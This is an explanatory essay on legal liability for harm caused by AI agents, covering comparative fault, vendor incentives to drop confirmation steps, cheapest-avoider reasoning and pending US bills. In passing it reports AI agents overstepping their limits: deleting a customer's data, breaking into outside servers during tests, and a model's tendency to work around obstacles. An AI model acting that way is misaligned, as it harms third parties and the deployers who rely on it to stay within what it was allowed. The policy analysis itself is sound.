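In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. CBT News reports that the award against Tesla was $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed, and business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief in July asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict.

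The news site Electrek argues that McGee looked for his phone because Tesla's marketing had convinced him that Autopilot would prevent a crash. That may be true, but the plaintiffs also made arguments about design, so it is unclear from the verdict how much the marketing contributed. The jury still found McGee 67% responsible, so any trust he placed in Autopilot did not fully excuse him.

Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that a driver who sued Tesla after such a finding would collect nothing in most states, because those states bar claimants who are mostly to blame. The same rules could apply to a deployer that left its agent unsupervised. If the deployer lost $100,000 and a court found it 67% at fault, it could recover $33,000 from the vendor in California, which has no such bar, and nothing in Texas. A blameless third party could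 still recover from the vendor, as the victims in Key Largo did.

A company usually has less excuse than a driver. It can read the documentation, test the agent on copied data and take its time deciding how closely to supervise it. If the brochure promises "zero management" and the manual tells customers to approve deletions, a competent IT department should believe the manual. A consumer like Alice has much more reason to believe the advertisement, so a court should find her less careless for trusting it.

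The deployer's trust in the vendor's claims matters more when the deployer sues the vendor for misleading it. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor exaggerated the income of his practice to a buyer, who had a chance to check the papers and did not. The English Court of Appeal still let the buyer out of the deal. If the vendor lied, English courts will not reduce the damages because the deployer was careless, as the House of Lords held in *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping* (2002). But these rules only decide what the vendor owes its customer. If the agent has broken into someone else's server, the server's owner can fairly reply that the deployer should bear the consequences of relying on the vendor's marketing.

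### Why a vendor might still drop a safeguard

Customers dislike interruptions, so an agent that never stops to ask can be easier to sell. Suppose, with invented figures, that dropping a confirmation step before deletions gains a vendor $400 per customer a year in extra sales and saved costs, but raises each customer's yearly chance of a $500,000 loss from 0.1% to 1%. The added expected loss is 0.9% × $500,000 = $4,500 per customer, so the vendor and its customers together are worse off by $4,100 per customer each year.

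If customers cannot see the added risk, the vendor's decision depends on how much of the loss it has to bear.

| Vendor's share of the added loss | Vendor's expected cost | Vendor's gain from dropping the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $400 |
| The first $12,000 of each loss, under a liability cap | $108 | $292 |
| A tenth | $450 | −$50 |
| All of it | $4,500 | −$4,100 |

In this example, a vendor keeps the step if it bears more than about 8.9% of the loss ($400 ÷ $4,500), which is a fairly small share. A vendor that bears a tenth therefore keeps it, while one that bears nothing or has a $12,000 cap drops it.

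Informed buyers could have the same effect without a lawsuit. If they recognised a tenth of the added risk, they would pay $450 a year less for the agent without the step, and the vendor would lose money by removing it. A bank that tests software before buying it may notice that much of the risk, but a small firm probably won't, because nobody publishes reliable accident rates for it to compare.

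Reputation restrains vendors less than one might expect. With 10,000 customers, the vendor gains $4 million a year by dropping the step and causes about 90 additional serious losses. If one in ten of these becomes public, each public incident would have to cost the vendor about $444,000 in lost business to make keeping the step worthwhile. Publicity clearly has some effect, since Railway extended its deletion delay after Crane's post about PocketOS, but that change came after the loss. The FTC also alleges that Air AI kept selling licences after admitting to existing customers that it could not afford their refunds, so new buyers evidently did not find out in time. Air AI is an extreme example, because an established vendor has more repeat business to lose.

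A false sales claim raises the vendor's expected cost if it lets some customers recover more than the cap. Suppose a tenth of the customers who suffered a loss could prove fraud and recover all $500,000, while the rest recovered $12,000. The vendor's expected cost would rise from $108 to about $547 per customer, and dropping the step would no longer save the vendor money.

The vendor could avoid that extra cost by keeping the step or by changing the advertisement. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Tesla responded to regulatory pressure in California by dropping the name "Autopilot" from its marketing and using terms such as "Traffic Aware Cruise Control". A more accurate name helps buyers judge how much supervision a product needs, but it does not make the product safer for a stranger who never saw the advertisement.

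## Which liability rule would give each party the right incentives?

A good liability rule makes each party take the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. Sometimes the vendor can prevent the harm more cheaply and sometimes the deployer can, so a rule that always puts the whole loss on the same party will often fail to do this. Rules that also hold the other party responsible for its own carelessness do better. It is harder to decide who should pay when nobody was careless.

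### The cheapest avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the sum of the harm from accidents and the expense of preventing them. One way to do this is to place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has an incentive to work out whether a precaution is worth its cost. The court only has to decide who was best placed to make that comparison, rather than make it itself as Judge Hand's test requires.

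The cheapest avoider may have done nothing wrong, and may not even have helped to build the agent. In the PocketOS case it was probably Railway, which already had a deletion delay that it could extend. A statute that made only vendors and deployers liable would have given Railway no reason to extend it.

Which party can prevent an accident at the lowest cost also depends on the kind of accident. A model developer can test once, for all its customers, whether a model works around obstacles, but it can't find an access token that one customer left in the wrong file.

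### A calculation with two parties

In the earlier invented example, an agent has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $500,000 loss. Assume here that the loss falls entirely on third parties. The deployer can narrow the agent's credentials and separate the backups for $2,000 a year. The vendor can add a confirmation step for $100 a year per customer. Each precaution removes 90% of whatever risk remains.

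| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of loss | Expected loss | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 1% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Deployer's only | $2,000 | 0.1% | $500 | $2,500 |
| Vendor's only | $100 | 0.1% | $500 | $600 |
| Both | $2,100 | 0.01% | $50 | $2,150 |

The best result is for the vendor to add its step and the deployer to do nothing more. Once the vendor's step is in place, the deployer's precaution would cost $2,000 and prevent only another $450 of expected loss.

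The answer is reversed if the costs are reversed. Suppose the deployer can protect its data for $100 by moving a stray token, while the vendor must spend $2,000 per customer on a filter that recognises dangerous requests. The total cost is then $600 if only the deployer acts and $2,500 if only the vendor does. If each precaution cost $100, both would be worth taking, for a total of $250.

The next table compares liability rules in the two situations, assuming that courts get the facts right, everyone can pay, and the vendor and deployer don't bargain with each other.

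| Rule | Total if the vendor's precaution is the cheap one | Total if the deployer's precaution is the cheap one |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Negligence for both | $600 | $600 |
| Strict liability for the vendor only | $600 | $2,500 |
| Strict liability for the deployer only | $2,500 | $600 |
| Strict liability for one, with a claim against the other if it was careless | $600 | $600 |

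Strict liability for the vendor alone fails when the deployer could take a cheaper precaution. The vendor spends $2,000 to avoid $4,500 of liability, while the deployer doesn't spend $100 on its own precaution because it would pay nothing after an accident.

Bargaining could fix this. A vendor in that position would be $2,000 a year better off if the customer moved the token, so any discount between $100 and $2,000 would leave both better off. But the vendor would have to check that the customer had moved it. Herbosch doubts that bargaining will solve the problem for AI agents, because even the developer cannot fully predict what an agent will do and so cannot tell customers what risk they are taking.

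### Care and the amount of activity

Even the $600 outcomes leave an expected loss of $500 a year. Under negligence the victims bear it, because the vendor and the deployer have both done everything the law requires. This is why, as the Harvard economist Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), a negligence rule can make people careful but gives them no reason to limit how much they do of something that remains risky even with care. For example, a court will ask how fast a motorist was driving, but not whether the trip was worth making.

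Suppose a firm saves $300 a year on each agent it uses instead of ordinary software, after paying for the confirmation step, but each agent costs third parties an average of $500 a year. Under negligence the firm will use the agents anyway. Under strict liability it would have to pay for those losses, so it would go back to ordinary software. A court could find the firm careless for using agents at all, but it would need to know how much each one was worth to the firm, and probably only the firm knows that.

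Strict liability has the opposite weakness, as Shavell also showed. Victims who always receive full compensation have no reason to limit their own risky activity. This hardly matters for a stranger whose server an agent attacks without warning, but matters more for a business that invites agents into its systems to bring in customers.

The effect of strict liability also depends on who pays. If the vendor pays, it will add about $500 to the yearly price. If that price is flat, a firm whose agent summarises meetings pays as much as one whose agent maintains a hospital's records, so the price does little to discourage the dangerous use. If the deployer pays for its own agent's accidents, its costs depend on how it uses the agent. The choice is easier for a developer's internal tests, like those that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because one company decides both how many tests to run and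 how carefully to run them.

### Negligence for everyone

Most of IMDA's working group thought that the common law, including contract and negligence, could deal with many cases involving agents. The Trump America AI Act, a US discussion draft from early 2026, would put a duty similar to the one in negligence into statute. It would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

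Negligence does well in the table because the table assumes that a careless company always pays. In practice, many victims will not sue, and some who do will fail to prove what happened. Suppose the $2,000 precaution is the only one available. A company that skips it faces $5,000 a year in expected claims if every victim sues and wins. If fewer than 40% do, the company saves money by being careless. The $100 precaution is much less vulnerable to this problem, because skipping it saves money only if fewer than 2% of victims succeed.

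A negligence rule creates even worse incentives if the law gives the victim no claim. If a court held that a vendor owed strangers no duty to prevent purely financial loss, the vendor would have no legal reason to spend even $100 on protecting them. The record-keeping duties and presumptions the working group suggested would help victims prove carelessness but would not create a duty of care.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt compares AI agents to human agents in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). Principals usually control human agents with incentives, monitoring and the threat of enforcement, but these methods may work badly on software that acts very fast and makes decisions that are hard to interpret. Kolt therefore argues that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, built around inclusivity, visibility and liability. Visibility matters under any liability rule, because a victim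 who cannot find out whose agent entered a server has nobody to sue.

### Strict liability for developers

Herbosch's law-and-economics analysis favours strict liability for developers, with exceptions. Herbosch first considers whether each person chose to rely on the AI. A doctor who uses an agent to read scans can decide how far to trust it, but the patient may not know that it exists. A cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car is in the same position as the patient. Leaving the loss with such people does not improve safety, because they could not have taken any precaution against the AI. Herbosch would therefore let them claim against both the developer and the deployer.

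The developer would be strictly liable unless the harm resulted from a deployer's informed and voluntary decision, or unless the agent produced large benefits for other people. The deployer would be liable only for negligence, but the standard would rise with how much the deployer knew about the agent's limits. If the agent were simple and the deployer fully informed, the deployer's liability would be close to strict.

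Herbosch's version of strict liability gives the developer a good reason to disclose specific weaknesses, since a deployer that knows of them has to take more care. But the vendor and deployer would still argue over what the deployer knew and how freely it chose, so this version would save less in legal costs than plain strict liability.

The law professor Gabriel Weil goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil is mainly concerned with disasters too large for any company to pay for or insure against. The paper proposes treating building and deploying the most advanced systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, which carries strict liability. Courts would also award punitive damages for smaller accidents that came close to being much worse.

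Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer worth $10 billion uses a training method that causes one $100 billion catastrophe for every 1,000 minor break-ins. The developer could never pay the last $90 billion, so ordinary damages give it no reason to worry about that part of the harm. Adding $90 million to the damages for each minor break-in would make up the difference.

The logic is sound, but courts applying the proposal would need to know how many minor incidents there are for each catastrophe, and nobody knows that. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a break-in that cost its victim $100,000 could hardly support a $90 million award.

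### Strict liability for deployers, with a claim against vendors

A victim can often find the deployer more easily than the company that trained the model, and the deployer decided to use an agent. Both are reasons to make the deployer pay first and then let it recover the money from a careless vendor. IMDA's working group discussed a similar arrangement, in which one company compensates the victim and claims contributions from the others. The group thought the law might choose that company for its ability to pay or its closeness to the events, but expected the choice to be complicated.

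The European Parliament recommended a version of this in October 2020. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been strictly liable and required to carry insurance, but could have recovered money from the maker of a defective system. The European Commission did not adopt that model in its own proposals. Britain already has a comparable rule for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays the victim and can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer, so the victim does not have to wait for the companies to settle who was at fault.

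If the deployer's contract with the vendor caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, the vendor may again save money by leaving out the confirmation step. The rule therefore works only if the law also stops vendors from setting such low caps.

It would also be harsh on consumers. Alice could not afford to pay a cloud provider's losses and then sue Company Y to recover the money. For agents sold to the public, the vendor should pay first.

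### Limits by use or amount

Some members of the working group saw limited strict liability as a middle ground. The law could restrict it to high-risk uses or consumer products, or cap the damages. It could also limit claims to victims within a set number of steps from the agent. In Alice's case, a one-step limit might cover the cloud provider Z but exclude the customers whose files leaked. Yet the customers seem to have the stronger claim, since they had no control over the security of their files, while Z at least controlled its own.

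A liability cap weakens the incentive to take expensive precautions before it weakens the incentive to take cheap ones. In the two-party example, a precaution cuts the yearly chance of an accident by 0.9 percentage points. A strictly liable vendor will spend $100 on it if the cap is above about $11,100 ($100 ÷ 0.009), but will spend $2,000 only if the cap is above about $222,000. A moderate cap can therefore preserve the incentive for simple safeguards, such as confirmation steps, while keeping the largest claims insurable. The European Parliament's version had caps of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain financial losses.

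A stronger justification for a limit by use comes from comparing agents with the people they replace. Suppose a human engineer causes an average of $800 of losses a year, including $200 through negligence, while an agent doing the same job causes $500. If the firm is liable for its engineer's negligence but strictly liable for its agent, it pays $200 for the engineer and $500 for the agent. It then has a reason to keep the engineer, even though the engineer causes greater losses.

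This objection is strong for everyday accidents such as deleted files, but much weaker for break-ins. An employee who deliberately broke into a stranger's server to finish a task would commit an intentional wrong, and the employer might be vicariously liable even if it had not been careless. Strict liability for an agent that does the same thing would only remove an advantage the firm gets from using software instead of an employee. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger if the rule covers only intrusions into outsiders' systems rather than everything an agent does.

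### Moral hazard, innovation and firms that cannot pay

Moral hazard means people take less care when somebody else will pay. Members of IMDA's working group raised two moral hazard concerns about strict liability.

One concern was that users would stop using agents responsibly. This is a good reason to reduce a careless user's own compensation, and to let the vendor recover from a careless deployer after paying a third party. But compensating a blameless stranger does not make the user careless, so the concern does not justify making the stranger prove the vendor's negligence.

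The other objection was that strict liability treats companies that invest in safety the same as those that do not. This is true after an accident, but over many customers and years, a strictly liable vendor would pay out $500 per customer a year with the confirmation step and $5,000 without it. The careful vendor still has a large advantage, although it cannot use its care as a defence. Some members thought it should not have that defence, since it had released the agent knowing that agents are unpredictable.

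The group also worried that open-ended liability would keep firms out of the market. Strict liability should discourage some uses, such as the agent that saves its owner $300 and costs strangers $500. It can also discourage worthwhile uses when outsiders benefit. If that agent also fixed public software, giving other people $400 of benefit, it would do more good than harm, but its owner would still abandon it rather than pay $500.

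Herbosch suggests that society could share the cost in such cases through subsidies or compulsory insurance. A subsidy for the useful work is better than a general reduction in liability, which would also make carelessness cheaper. With a $250 subsidy, the owner would keep the agent and still lose money whenever it was careless. Since every vendor would claim that its own agent deserves the subsidy, a government would have to identify which ones do.

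Strict liability does less to restrain a company that cannot pay in full, a problem Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A start-up with $100,000 can lose no more than that, even if its agent causes $500,000 of damage. The $2,000 precaution would cut its expected liability by only $900 a year (0.9% × $100,000), so the start-up has no financial reason to take it. Negligence has almost the same problem, since a careless start-up would expect to pay only $1,000 a year.

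Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer that must pay $500,000 will charge more to a firm without the precaution. But if insurers cannot price the risk or refuse to cover it, compulsory insurance effectively bans small firms. The law could instead make a richer company in the chain answer for a poorer one, or require the precaution directly and punish firms that omit it, even if nobody has been harmed yet. For very dangerous uses, direct rules seem necessary whatever the liability regime, because liability does not deter companies if none of them could pay the compensation.

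### The bills before Congress

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. It defines "developer" broadly enough to cover the company that trains a model and the vendor that builds an agent on it. "Deployer" covers anyone who uses or operates the system, so it includes PocketOS and Alice.

A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties, and strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer would find it hard to argue that a model's tendency to work around obstacles was not part of its design. But a claimant alleging careless design would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, as under existing product law.

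Under the bill, a deployer would be liable only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A firm that carelessly left a powerful access token where its agent could read it would have done neither. This gives deployers the wrong incentive when they could easily prevent the harm. State negligence law would probably still apply to the firm, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

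Three other provisions would change how losses move along the chain:

- If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer takes its place and can seek repayment from it. A right to be repaid by an insolvent company is worth little, but the risk gives deployers a reason to avoid vendors that could not pay for an accident.
- Developers could not use contracts to limit liability unreasonably. A cap of twelve months' fees would be open to challenge.
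- "Harm" includes financial injury, which ordinary product liability law mostly excludes. Yet the list of those who may sue names individuals and attorneys general, not companies. PocketOS might therefore have no claim of its own, even though the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses.

The bill would also apply to harm from before it became law, if the lawsuit was filed afterwards. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, says this raises concerns about due process and fairness. Applying the bill to past harm also does nothing for incentives, because companies cannot go back and take precautions they omitted.

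The AI LEAD Act was still in committee in June 2026, according to BillTrack50. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft published by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This is close to the limited rule for break-ins. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it one of the two strongest and most comprehensive AI bills so far. It was not law as of 4 December 2026.

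In Alice's case, the SAFE AI Act would help Z because Z would no longer have to show which company had been careless. The Act's effect on precautions would depend on whether the model developer could recover damages from Company Y for leaving out an approval step. Without that right, the Act would have the same weakness as strict liability for the vendor alone. Most of the draft's measures would also not take effect for 18 months.

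Other proposals differ mainly in whom they target. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The hacking bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would apply to companies that operate agents as well as those that develop them. On 1 October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill, but Roll Call described it that day as upcoming.

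Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports the senators' argument that holding both makers and users liable would give companies more reason to prevent attacks. Liability for both fits the two-party calculation better than liability for developers alone. The criminal penalties in Hawley and Murphy's bill are harder to justify for a company that took every reasonable precaution, because they punish the company without compensating the victim.

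### Whether to try existing law first

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing law would be more effective. The administration has also threatened to act itself. On 9 October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not say what would happen if they failed to do so.

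The best argument for waiting to legislate is that the party that can prevent accidents at the lowest cost may change. If models become much better at following instructions, most accidents might result from deployers' careless instructions, and a 2026 statute holding developers liable would then target the wrong party. Judges can adjust case by case. In negligence cases they already consider what each party could have done, so negligence law does not depend on a legislature guessing correctly.

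But courts can adjust the law only if suitable cases reach them. Eastland found few precedents on who pays for an agent's harm or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct a model to do. Disputes that end in settlement or arbitration leave such questions open, and Hugging Face has not sued.

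Legislators therefore have more reason to delay a general rule of strict liability than to delay duties to keep records and report serious incidents. A strict liability rule would be hard to design now, because nobody knows how often agents cause harm or which precautions work best. The record-keeping and reporting duties carry much less risk of choosing the wrong party. They would help victims under any liability rule and produce the evidence legislators need to choose one.
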